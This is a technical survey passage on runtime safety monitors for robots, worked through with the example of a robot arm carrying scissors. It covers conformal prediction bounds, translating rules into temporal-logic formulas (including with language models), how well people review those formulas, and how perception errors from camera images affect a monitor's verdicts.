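A predictive monitor is designed to forecast violations while the robot is working, usually a few seconds ahead, whereas a search in simulation finds them before the robot starts work.

Suppose the arm carries scissors at 1 m/s towards someone who is standing still, and it needs 0.25 m to brake. A monitor for rule C could raise the alarm at three distances:

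- At 0.49 m it can **detect** the violation, because the arm has already broken the rule.
- At 0.70 m it can **deduce** that a violation is now unavoidable, because even full braking would leave the scissors 0.45 m from the person. For this it needs to know the braking distance.
- At 1.5 m it can only **predict** a violation, because the arm may still turn away and the person may leave.

A monitor can help prevent a violation only if it predicts it early enough. A fixed margin, such as the 0.9 m for switching to a simpler controller, is a crude prediction that ignores where people are heading. A monitor that predicts people's movements could let the arm keep working near someone walking away and react early to someone hurrying towards it.

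Such predictions are sometimes wrong, so the monitor needs a bound on their error. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to compute a guaranteed error bound for a learned model's predictions.

### A lower bound on the score

The method works for rules with a time limit, so rule C becomes "for the next 2 s, the scissors stay at least 0.5 m from every person". It has five steps:

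1. Record many runs of the arm and divide them into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train a model on the training set to predict the next 2 s of a run from what has happened so far.
3. Cut off every held-out run at the same point, predict the rest, and compute the robustness score of the prediction. Then compute the true score from the rest of the recording. The error is the predicted score minus the true one, so a positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
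4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. With n held-out runs and a permitted error rate δ, take the error at position (n + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up.
5. During operation, subtract this error from each predicted score. The result is the certified score.

With 99 held-out runs and a permitted error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest error is 0.22 m. If the model predicts a score of 0.30 m for a new run, the certified score is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08 m.

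Step 4 works because, if the new run comes from the same conditions as the held-out runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 errors. With 90% probability it is among the 90 smallest, and then the true score is at least the certified one. This holds however poor the prediction model is, but a poor model makes larger errors, so the monitor certifies fewer runs.

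If the predicted score is 0.15 m, the certified score is −0.07 m. This doesn't mean a violation is likely, since the model still predicts that the arm will keep the rule by 15 cm. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that triggers a safety override whenever the lowest plausible score is negative. This policy is cautious, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many of its alarms are false. A monitor has to apply the same five steps to the negated rule to certify that a violation is coming.

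An error rate of 10% is high for an arm with scissors. At 1%, the position in step 4 is 99, so the monitor has to subtract the largest of the 99 errors. If that error is 0.45 m, the prediction of 0.30 m gets a certified score of −0.15 m. An error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 held-out runs.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method with a target of 95%. In an F-16 fighter simulator, the rule was that the altitude must not drop below a limit in the next 2 s. With 5,680 held-out runs, the true score was at least as high as the certified score in 96 of 100 test flights. For two controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane, with only 200 held-out runs each, this held in 95 of 100 tests for both. No flight with a positive certified score broke the rule, but one car with a positive certified score did.

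### Which condition may fail, and when

The certified score does not show which part of a rule is at risk. Lindemann and colleagues call the five steps above the direct method, and they also propose an indirect one. It bounds the error of the predicted positions at each future moment and then computes the lowest score that these bounds allow. For the same prediction as before, the result could look like this:

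| Time from now | Predicted distance | Error bound | Lowest plausible distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.10 m | 0.12 m | 0.98 m | 0.48 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.90 m | 0.25 m | 0.65 m | 0.15 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.80 m | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | −0.10 m |
| 2.0 s | 1.20 m | 0.55 m | 0.65 m | 0.15 m |

The indirect method gives a score of −0.10 m where the direct method certified 0.08 m, but it also shows that the danger is about 1.5 s ahead, so the arm's planner could move the scissors away by then. If the rule also limited the gripper's force, the table would have a second set of margins, and the planner could tell which condition was at risk.

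The indirect method is more cautious because all its error bounds must hold at once. The original version splits the permitted error rate among the predicted moments. With 20 moments in 2 s, each gets 0.5% instead of 10%, which requires at least 199 held-out runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) avoids this split. It scales the errors at each moment by the largest error found there in a separate set of runs, then keeps only the largest scaled error from each held-out run. That leaves one number per run, so 99 runs are enough again.

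With either method, the model predicts movements rather than scores, so an engineer can change the distance in rule C from 0.5 m to 0.6 m without retraining the model.

### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee is an average over runs like the held-out ones. It does not hold separately for each situation, and a rare situation can be much worse than the average. Suppose the arm meets 1,000 people, of whom 950 are adults who walk up to the table and 50 are children who run. The model has seen few running children and expects them to slow down:

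| | Runs | True score at least the certified score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults walking | 950 | 893 | 94% |
| Children running | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 903 | 90.3% |

The 90% guarantee holds, but in the other 40 runs with children, the monitor may have certified a positive score while the child came within 0.5 m of the scissors. It would then have missed 80% of the most dangerous approaches.

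The 90% is also an average over possible sets of held-out runs. An engineer has only one such set, which may contain unusually easy runs. With 99 held-out runs, the true rate for a particular set is usually between about 84% and 95%. With 999, it is usually within two percentage points of 90%. The held-out examples must be separate runs, because 99 moments from one run are too similar for the ranking argument to work.

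The guarantee also covers only one prediction per run. A monitor that makes a new prediction every 0.1 s has many chances to be wrong, so a bound that holds for the whole run has to be much more conservative. Hoxha and colleagues measured the difference with their image-based monitor, which judges the recent past rather than forecasting. On recorded Waymo drives, the monitor certified enough clearance in front of the car at 96.9% of moments when the 90% guarantee covered one random moment per drive, but at only 64.1% when the guarantee covered the entire drive.

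One remedy for rare situations is to calibrate each kind of behaviour separately. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative model to produce many possible futures from the current state. A classifier sorts the futures by kind, such as a car turning left, turning right or going straight on, and each kind gets its own guaranteed range of scores. For the arm, a single range might run from −0.4 m to 1.5 m, which is too wide to be useful. Separate ranges might be 1.1 m to 1.5 m if the person walks past and −0.4 m to −0.1 m if the person reaches for the table. In tests on simulated driving and navigation, the separate ranges were much narrower in total than a single range.

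However, the separate ranges do not show which future will happen. They also require enough examples of each kind, with at least nine held-out runs per kind for a 10% error rate. If 5% of the people are running children, 99 held-out runs will contain only about five examples of them. When the classifier is learned, the guarantee applies to the groups it forms, so a running child misclassified as a walking adult is covered only by the average guarantee for that group.

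Zhao and colleagues suggest another remedy, in which a second model estimates how large the prediction error will be in the current situation. The monitor subtracts more when that estimate is high. This helps with running children only if the second model estimates a large error for them, and the guarantee still holds only on average.

### When conditions change

All of this assumes that the robot works in the same conditions as the held-out runs. If engineers recorded those runs in a simulator, or before a school class visited the workshop, the 90% no longer holds.

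The robust version by Zhao and colleagues allows for a limited change in conditions. One measure of this change is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If running children rise from 5% to 10% of approaches and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.05. To keep the 90% guarantee, the monitor must then use the 95th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 90th. If that error is 0.27 m, the certified score in the example falls from 0.08 m to 0.03 m.

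If the distance is 0.10 or more, no finite bound exists, however many held-out runs there are. This is because 10% of runs under the new conditions could be of a kind nobody has recorded, with errors of any size, and these alone would account for the whole permitted error rate.

Small changes can use up much of this allowance. In one test, a simulated Franka robot arm carried a box to a target, showed it to a human inspector on the way, and had to move slowly near the inspector. Shifting the box's starting area by 1 cm along two axes produced an estimated distance of 0.051, about a quarter of the 20% error rate that the test permitted. In a simpler test, the noise added to a simulated aircraft's recorded altitude increased from 3 to 3.5 feet, and only the robust version of the direct method reached its 80% target.

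The robust version's weakness is that someone has to know how much conditions will change. Zhao and colleagues estimated the change for the arm from 800 runs in each set of conditions. But an engineer who has 800 runs from the new conditions can calibrate the monitor on those and doesn't need the robust version, while an engineer without such runs has to guess how much change to allow for.

A later study, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extends the method to groups of robots. Its example is a simulated swarm of five drones that fly between obstacles and must stay in contact with an observer on the ground. The drones flew slightly slower in the tests than in the held-out runs. The table gives the share of 100 test runs in which the true score was at least the certified one, for a target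 of 70%:

| Prediction model | Direct method | Indirect method |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 78% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 69% | 100% |
| Transformer | 87% | 100% |

With 100 test runs, 69% is compatible with the target. The 100% results do not by themselves show that a monitor is useful, because a monitor can always reach 100% by certifying very low scores. The indirect method did certify lower scores than the direct one. The transformer was the least accurate of the three models and produced the lowest certified scores.

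The indirect method can also be slow. For ten drones, one version took 7.8 s per run to compute its bounds, compared with 0.09 s for the direct method. Another version, which bounds the error in each condition's score rather than in each position, took 0.19 s.

Other approaches use data from the new conditions. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to held-out runs that are more typical of those conditions. If running children have become twice as common, each held-out run that includes one counts for more in the ranking of errors. The paper uses this weighting to learn STL rules from data, but a monitor could use it too. The weighting cannot help with situations that are missing from the held-out runs.

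Adaptive methods adjust the bound during operation. The monitor receives the true distance 2 s after each prediction, so it can subtract more from the predicted distance after a miss and slightly less after a success. Over time, the share of misses approaches the permitted rate, even if conditions keep changing. But the monitor subtracts more only after a miss, so the adjustment may not protect the first child who runs up to the table. Hoxha and colleagues list combining adaptive methods with their own guarantees as future work.

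### Predicting with a model of the robot

Reachability analysis computes every state that the robot and the people around it could reach within a certain time, however unlikely, and checks whether any of these states breaks the rule. This requires a model of how the robot moves and assumed limits on how people move. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish two main kinds. Set propagation moves a whole set of possible states forward in time, step by step. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis can work backwards from the forbidden states to find all the states from which the robot can no longer guarantee avoiding them.

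Suppose people move at up to 2 m/s and the arm holds the scissors still. Anyone less than 1.5 m away could come closer than 0.5 m within half a second. A reachability monitor that predicts half a second ahead would raise an alarm for a child running at 2 m/s, even if such children are rare, and for an adult standing 1.4 m away reading a label. The conformal monitor would probably not raise an alarm for the adult, but it might also fail to raise one for the child.

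Reachability tools usually compute a set of reachable states that is somewhat too large, because the exact set is too hard to compute. If this set overlaps with the forbidden states, the overlap may contain only states the robot cannot actually reach, so the correct answer is "unknown". The calculation is also often too slow to repeat while the robot is working.

Neural predictive monitoring replaces the slow calculation with a fast imitation. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, describe how it works:

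1. Choose many possible states of the robot and its surroundings.
2. For each state, let the slow tool determine whether a violation could follow within the time limit. Treat "unknown" as "unsafe".
3. Train a neural network to give the same answers.
4. Use held-out states and conformal prediction to determine which answers are plausible for a new state.

If only "safe" or only "unsafe" is plausible, the monitor reports that result. If both or neither is plausible, it rejects the network's prediction as unreliable, and the robot can slow down as a precaution. The network is fast enough to use during operation, but unlike the model of Lindemann and colleagues, it must be retrained for every new rule.

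Cairoli and colleagues also describe a variant with separate guarantees for safe and unsafe states. This matters when dangers are rare, because a network that always outputs "safe" could not meet a separate 90% guarantee for the unsafe states. Both guarantees cover only agreement with the slow tool. If the tool's model limits people to 2 m/s and a child runs at 3 m/s, the network can match the tool's output exactly and still miss the violation.

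## Turning rules written in words into formulas

Monitors, falsification tools and predictors all need a formula. Someone has to write it, usually starting from a sentence such as rule C: while the arm holds a sharp object, it stays at least 0.5 m from every person. Most people would understand this sentence at once, but an engineer who wants to formalise it must first answer several questions:

- Is an object sharp if its blade is covered, or if the scissors are closed?
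- Does the 0.5 m start at the gripper, at the tip of the blade or at the nearest part of the arm?
- Is a single reading of 0.49 m a violation, or must the arm stay too close for some time?
- Does "every person" include a colleague who has asked for the scissors? If so, the rule forbids every handover.

### Two formulas for the same rule

Suppose two engineers agree to measure from the tip of the blade but disagree about short breaches. One writes a strict formula, G (sharp → far). The other worries about false alarms from noisy readings and writes a tolerant formula, G (sharp → F[0, 0.2] far), which allows a breach if the distance is back to at least 0.5 m within 0.2 s. Here is part of a run in which the arm holds scissors throughout:

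| Time | Distance | Strict condition | Tolerant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.55 m | holds | holds |
| 0.1 s | 0.48 m | fails | holds |
| 0.2 s | 0.47 m | fails | holds |
| 0.3 s | 0.53 m | holds | holds |

The run violates the strict formula and satisfies the tolerant one. The tolerant formula also allows the arm to run all day with two of every three readings at 0.4 m and the third at 0.5 m, which neither engineer wants.

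The choice of measuring point can matter just as much. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a grid of nine cells, with the middle cell off limits. The planner rejected any push that it predicted would break the rule. They then scored the same 400 runs under different readings of "in the cell":

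| What counts as being in the middle cell | Runs that kept the rule |
|---|---|
| Centre of the cube, when it is at rest | 97.8% |
| Centre of the cube, anywhere on its path | 94.8% |
| Any part of the cube, when it is at rest | 83.3% |
| Any part of the cube, anywhere on its path | 65.5% |

The arm behaved identically in all four rows, and each row fits the wording of the rule. Waldner and colleagues suggest that whoever drafts a rule should also state how to measure compliance. Otherwise an engineer chooses the measure, and the people who wanted the rule may never learn of that choice.

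### Patterns, structured English and examples

Many rules resemble ones that somebody has already formalised. In 1999, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published a catalogue of specification patterns, which are formula templates with blanks for the predicates. Rule B fits the "response" pattern (whenever one thing happens, another follows), and rule A fits the "precedence" pattern (one thing happens only after another). An engineer who fills in a template is unlikely to forget an "always" or misplace a bracket, but still has to define the predicates, for example by deciding whether a covered blade counts as sharp.

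Structured English, as in NASA's FRET tool, works in a similar way. Each permitted sentence translates into exactly one formula, but the engineer can still choose a sentence that doesn't express the intended rule.

Specification mining produces formulas from recorded behaviour, so they describe what the robot did, which may not be what it should do. If the arm happened to stay 0.8 m from people in every recording, the formula could set a limit of 0.8 m. If the arm regularly carried scissors past people's hands, the formula might not forbid that. Mined formulas can also be hard to read. In one published example, which of two further conditions applies depends on whether a quantity z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Manganaris and colleagues note that researchers who used mined specifications to train robots mostly tested the results in very simple simulated environments.

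A newer method asks a person about examples. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, start with a few traces that the user has labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Their program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels, picks two, and generates a trace on which they disagree. The user's label for that trace eliminates at least one of the two. If no trace can separate them, they mean the same thing and the program drops one. For the strict and tolerant versions of rule C, such a trace could be the run in the table above, and the user would only have to say whether the arm's behaviour was acceptable. (The program cannot yet handle distances or time limits, because it uses finite-trace LTL.)

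In tests on 36 formulas, the program found the correct formula every time when it compared all the candidates, which numbered up to 5.1 million. It needed about six questions on average, after ten initial traces. However, the "user" in these tests was another program that had the correct formula. A real user may give inconsistent answers or may not have decided what should happen in an unusual case.

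### Translation by language models

The most direct method is to have a program translate the sentence into a formula. An early attempt, in 2009, only sorted sentences into known patterns. Researchers later trained language models on pairs of sentences and formulas. NL2TL (2023) is one such translator, and Lang2LTL (2023) translated commands for robots in environments it had not seen. Such training needs many correct pairs, which do not exist for most kinds of rule, so newer systems mostly prompt a general-purpose language model. The model usually writes one formula, and nothing checks what it means.

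Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, add such a check. Their system, NeuroSTAR, has several formulas written for the same sentence and uses automata to find out where they differ. It works in six steps:

1. Two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each write two formulas in finite-trace LTL, one with little randomness and one with more. They may use only predicates from a given list.
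2. A program rejects formulas that contain syntax errors or predicates that are not on the list, and asks for a correction.
3. The program turns each formula into a finite automaton. By combining the automata, it finds traces that only this formula accepts, and traces that this formula rejects but another accepts.
4. It selects up to five traces of each kind, chosen to cover as many of the differences as possible.
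5. A language model reads the original sentence and judges whether it allows each of these traces.
6. The models receive the judgements and all the current formulas, and write new ones. The process stops when the formulas are equivalent, or when at least three need few corrections and the most typical of them is close to another.

Suppose one model translates rule A as ¬release U box and another as G (release → box). The automata show that the first formula allows the arm to drop the scissors after passing the box, while the second forbids it. The judge only has to decide whether rule A allows this, which is easier than writing a correct formula.

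The procedure cannot detect an error that all four formulas share, because it then has no disagreement to judge. Saha and colleagues accept this limitation because, in their tests, the models were much more likely to agree on a correct formula than on a wrong one. One of the two models that wrote the formulas also served as the judge, so it may repeat its own misreading of a sentence.

### What counts as a correct translation

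One way to score a translation is to compare its text with a reference formula. Requiring an exact match can be too strict, because G (sharp → far) and ¬F (sharp ∧ ¬far) mean the same thing. Counting the symbols that differ can be too lenient, because F (sharp → far) differs from rule C by only one letter but is satisfied as soon as the gripper is empty once.

Logical equivalence is a better test. Two formulas are equivalent if they give the same verdict on every possible trace. A program can check this by comparing the formulas' automata. But the result is only yes or no, so a formula that fails in one rare case scores the same as one that is completely wrong.

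Comparing the traces that two formulas accept gives a graded measure of how much they differ. For the two versions of rule A, each moment has four possibilities, since the arm either releases or doesn't and is either over the box or not. That makes 20 traces of one or two moments. Each formula accepts 12 of them; 10 are accepted by both and 14 by at least one. The Jaccard distance, which NeuroSTAR uses, is the share of these 14 on which the formulas disagree, 4/14 or 0.29. If traces of three moments are included, it rises to 0.37. The score therefore depends on the chosen length, and it counts every trace equally, however likely the arm is to behave that way.

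All of these measures require a reference formula, so the score for an accurate translation of the wrong reading of a rule depends on which reading the reference uses.

### How accurate NeuroSTAR is

Saha and colleagues first examined four existing test sets, with 318 sentences in total, and found serious problems. In one set, 76 of 100 test sentences also appeared in the training data. Some of the reference formulas were wrong, trivial or unsuitable for finite traces. Many sentences were also ambiguous. In "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places, "first" could mean that the robot must not visit AP2 before AP1, but the reference formula allows it.

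They removed the duplicated and faulty examples, then made stricter versions of two sets by also removing 60 sentences with ambiguous timing. The table gives the share of formulas that were logically equivalent to the reference. The numbers of sentences are calculated from the reported counts and percentages.

| Test set | Sentences | NeuroSTAR | Prompting with five examples | AdaRule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
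| ConfoNL (robot instructions) | 98 | 87.8% | 86.2% | 77.6% |
| SynthNL (synthetic) | 95 | 75.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| SpecNL | 14 | 92.9% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| LangNL | 17 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 94.1% |
| ConfoNL, strict | 84 | 96.4% | 93.4% | 88.1% |
| SynthNL, strict | 49 | 100% | 97.4% | 81.6% |

AdaRule, the previous best system, learns translation guidelines from training examples. NeuroSTAR clearly beats it on the strict sets, but so does simple prompting. The automata add at most about five percentage points over prompting the same models, and nothing on SynthNL. On the two smallest sets, getting one sentence right or wrong changes the score by six or seven points.

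The strict sets measure how well a system translates sentences that have one clear meaning, but Rule C is ambiguous. For such a rule, the disagreements in step 3 may be more useful than the final formula, because an engineer could show them to the people who wrote the rule, whereas NeuroSTAR lets a language model decide.

### Traffic laws as formulas

Saha and colleagues also tried turning 108 sections of Virginia's driving code into formulas. These sections average 273 words, compared with 9 for the robot instructions, and contain many exceptions and references to other sections. The first four formulas were all equivalent to each other for 86.7% of the robot instructions but only 25.0% of the laws.

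There were no reference formulas for the laws, so the researchers used a weaker test. For each final formula, a program generated one of the shortest traces that violate it, and human raters judged whether that trace also breaks the law. They accepted 89 of the 106 traces they examined, or 84%. This does not mean that 84% of the formulas are correct, because a formula can pass on the one trace tested and still allow other behaviour the law forbids.

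In one of the paper's examples, Virginia law requires drivers to pull over as quickly as conditions permit when an emergency vehicle approaches with lights and siren on, and to stay there until it has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. In simplified form, NeuroSTAR's formula is *always (emergency vehicle approaching and no officer directing traffic → eventually (stopped at the roadside until it has passed))*. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a driver who ignores an ambulance and parks at the roadside twenty minutes later satisfies the formula, because the ambulance has already passed by then and the "until" condition is met immediately. A test that checks only violating traces cannot find this error.

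According to Saha and colleagues, the most common problem was missing vocabulary. A language model had produced a list of 352 predicates for the whole code, but some laws needed predicates that weren't on it. The law on aggressive driving describes several behaviours, such as speeding and following too closely, but its formula is only "the car never drives aggressively". A monitor would then need some other way to recognise aggressive driving, which was the difficult part of the law. Distances and speeds were often missing from the formulas for the same reason. If the list for the robot arm contained only "person near", the 1 m in rule B and the 0.5 m in rule C would become the same condition.

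Laws also specify what must happen after a violation, but an "always" formula does not. Waldner and colleagues use defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties and permissions in which one rule can override another. In their example, a cube must stay out of the middle cell, a green sign lifts the ban, and a cube that is there illegally must leave. A similar addition to rule C would require the arm to retreat once someone is too close to the scissors.

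Another possible way to test a formalised traffic rule is to check it against recordings of human drivers. If the formula flags many drivers, somebody has to find out whether the drivers or the formula is at fault. The five human drivers who passed the stopped school bus in Austin broke a clear law. But a formula for keeping a safe distance could also flag a careful driver at the moment another car cuts in, so it needs an exception for that case. A formula that agrees with how people usually drive could still be wrong, because it would permit any offence that is common among them.

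### Whether people can spot a wrong formula

If a program writes the formula, a person could check it before the monitor goes into use, but experiments suggest that people are bad at this. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 participants saw the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game and an STL specification for the robots on one team. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. An engineer who approves a formula for rule C must likewise decide whether everything the formula allows is acceptable.

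Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among three answers. They tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. The same mistake is dangerous with a safety rule, because a reviewer who imagines one run in which the tolerant formula works may never think of the arm that keeps coming back to 0.4 m.

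Each specification appeared as a formula, English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but were equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Siu told MIT News that formal specifications might be interpretable in a restricted sense, "but not for anything close to practical system validation".

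Writing formulas is also difficult, even for people with training. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate short English sentences into LTL. The students got 47% of the formulas wrong, and the researchers 28%. For translating LTL into English, the error rates were 23–24% for students and 15% for researchers. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, rule C becomes sharp → far, which applies only to the first moment of the run. If the gripper is empty when the arm starts, the monitor immediately reports a final "satisfied".

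In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether practice helps. Some of the 55 participants drew example paths before judging a specification, and software told some of these people whether each path satisfied it. Average accuracy was 62% without drawing, 66% with drawing and 67% with drawing and feedback. The differences were not significant, although the people who drew paths spent about twice as long on the task. With around 15 people per group after exclusions, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The overall average of 65% is not a clear improvement on the earlier 45%, because participants now had only two possible answers and guessing would give 50%.

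One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to lose, much as a falsification tool searches for behaviour that violates a specification. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software generate such cases, especially runs that barely satisfy the formula, and show them to the reviewer. For the tolerant version of rule C, the reviewer might see a run with the arm at 0.4 m in two of three readings.

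A tool called STL Debugger already shows users example signals for a draft formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which describes the tool and writes dangerous driving situations from an international standard in STL, reports that seeing these examples often revealed a gap between what a formula meant and what its writer intended, even for people with a background in logic. A computer game, *Tempus fugit* (2026), teaches beginners to read temporal logic. Neither has yet been shown to make reviewers more accurate, and the follow-up study is a reason not to assume that they do.

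### Hazards that no rule mentions

Suppose the arm is carrying an open cup of boiling water when someone walks up to the table. It stops within half a second, as rule B requires, and the sudden stop spills the water onto the person's hand. The arm has not released anything and is not holding a sharp object, so all three rules hold and the monitor reports no violation.

This limit applies to every monitor that checks written rules, however accurate its sensors and formulas are. Translation does not remove it, because a faithful translation of three rules that leave out hot water also leaves it out. It may also be the greatest danger. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

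Engineers can look for missing rules before the robot starts work, for example by asking how each object it may pick up could hurt someone. Some recent systems have a language model propose rules for the scene in front of the robot. An anomaly detector might miss the spill too, since this arm always stops abruptly for people. After an accident, engineers can write the missing rule and run it on old recordings. If the cameras captured what the arm was carrying, this could uncover earlier spills that nobody reported.

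## Deciding from camera images whether a condition holds

Evaluating the formula for rule C requires knowing, at every moment, whether the gripper holds something sharp and whether every person is at least 0.5 m away. Deciding such facts from sensor data is called grounding. To ground the first fact, a learned model has to find the gripper in a camera image, recognise the object next to it as scissors, and work out whether the gripper is holding the scissors or just passing in front of them.

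To decide whether a predicate holds in a camera image, engineers can train a classifier for each predicate (sometimes using only labels for whole rules), compute the predicate from an object detector's output, query a vision-language model, or compare the image with reference images.

Finding objects is easier than judging how they relate to each other. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), which uses vision-language models to describe a scene for a robot's planner, measured the two separately. On photographs of toy blocks, two of its three models had an F1 score of 1.000 for both. The third scored 0.958 for objects and 0.883 for predicates. An earlier system, ViLaIn, reached at most 0.560 for objects and 0.323 for predicates. A few blocks on a table are much simpler than a workshop with people in it, so the perfect scores may not carry over.

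The score also depends on what counts as a correct answer. *SkillWrapper* (2025) counts a vision-language model's answer to "the gripper holds the scissors" as correct if both objects are in the scene and the answer matches the image. It counts the general predicate "holds" as correct for an image only if the model is right about every combination of objects. This stricter count suits rule C, which covers every person. If a model is right about each person 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it is right about all five people in about 95% of images.

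### How small errors add up

Suppose nobody comes near the scissors, but a vision model wrongly reports someone within 0.5 m in 1% of frames. One such frame is enough for the monitor to report a violation of an "always" rule. If the errors are independent, the model gets 100 frames in a row right with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the monitor raises a false alarm in 63% of 100-frame runs. At ten frames a second, each run lasts ten seconds. To reduce the false alarm rate to 1% of runs, the model could be wrong in only about one frame in 10,000.

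"Eventually" (F) has the opposite weakness. A single frame misread as showing the arm over the box satisfies F box, so the monitor fails to detect that the arm never got there.

In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) study which formulas are immune to each of four faults in a monitor's input: an observation can be lost, repeated, swapped with its neighbour or corrupted (replaced by a different one). Rule C is immune to repeated and swapped frames because each frame passes or fails on its own. A lost frame can hide a breach but cannot cause a false alarm. A corrupted frame can do either, and a grounding error is a form of corruption.

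The usual remedy is to report a violation only after several bad frames in a row. The tolerant version of rule C from the previous section works this way. At ten frames a second, it can be broken only if someone is too close in three consecutive frames. If errors are independent, the probability that three given frames are all wrong is one in a million. A run of 100 frames contains 98 sets of three consecutive frames, so the chance of a false alarm falls from 63% to about 0.01%.

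Requiring three bad frames in a row makes detection slower and less sensitive. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 s, nearly half of the time that rule B allows. Suppose the model also misses a person who is too close in 10% of frames. If a breach lasts three frames, the model detects it in at least one of them 99.9% of the time, but in all three only 73% of the time. Requiring four of any five frames tolerates one miss, but the earliest alarm then comes 0.3 s after the first bad frame.

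### Errors that last

In practice, errors in neighbouring frames are often related. Suppose the model is still wrong in 1% of frames, but its errors come in bursts of ten, for example whenever sunlight reflects off the table. The table gives the chance of a false alarm in 100 frames:

| Errors | One bad frame | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| In bursts of ten frames | 10% | 10% | 10% |

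When a single frame is enough to raise an alarm, errors that come in bursts cause fewer false alarms than independent errors, because many wrong frames fall into the same run. But requiring three frames in a row removes hardly any of the false alarms caused by bursts. With this requirement, a monitor would raise a false alarm about once every three or four eight-hour shifts if errors were independent, and nearly 300 times a shift if they came in bursts. To filter out the bursts, it would have to wait for eleven frames in a row, and the alarm would come one second after the first of those frames.

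Whether errors in successive frames are related depends on their cause. In *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, errors in locating an oncoming car can be treated as independent from frame to frame if they are due to rain, but not if they are due to the car's reflective surface, because the surface stays the same. *PEM* (2023) lists other lasting causes, such as an object's colour, material and position, or something that blocks the view. Standard object-tracking methods assume that each detection succeeds or fails independently, which *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls unrealistic for complex detectors with frequent updates.

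A faster camera helps less than a faster distance sensor did in the sampling example, because two images taken 5 ms apart show the same reflection. A second sensor that fails for different reasons is more useful, and *PEM* notes that perception usually works better where several sensors' fields of view overlap.

### Checking whether detections make sense

An object detector outputs a list of objects for each frame and gives each object a class (such as "person"), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a bounding box. A tracker then gives each object an ID that should stay the same from frame to frame. STL is awkward to use on these lists because its formulas refer to a fixed number of signals, while the number of people in view changes. It also cannot compare an object in one frame with the same object in another.

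Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, can do both. Its formulas can contain "for every object" (∀) and "there is an object" (∃), and can store the time of a frame to refer back to it. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extended TQTL to spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL), which can also express whether two boxes overlap and by how much.

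One of their formulas is about an object that vanishes between frames. In simplified form it is:

G ∀x ((sure(x) ∧ inside(x) ∧ X gone(x)) → hidden(x))

"Sure" means the detector is highly confident about object x, "inside" means x is not close to the edge of the image, and "gone" means no object has x's ID. "Hidden" means another object's box overlaps x's box. In words, a clearly visible object may disappear only if it leaves the picture or something else covers it.

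This matters for rule C because of what happens when a person drops out of the list:

| Frame | Detected person | Confidence | Every person at least 0.5 m away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ID 7, 0.60 m from the scissors | 0.92 | yes |
| 2 | none | | yes |
| 3 | ID 7, 0.45 m from the scissors | 0.90 | no |

In frame 2, the condition holds only because the list contains nobody who could break it. If the detector never found the person again, rule C would hold for the rest of the run. The vanishing formula fails as soon as frame 2 arrives, so an operator knows not to rely on the verdict for rule C.

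The tool PerceMon (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) checks a similar formula backwards in time. If the detector is more than 80% confident about an object away from the image's edges, it must have detected the same object in the previous frame with more than 70% confidence. This formula fails at frame 3, when the person reappears, but it would miss a person who vanished for good.

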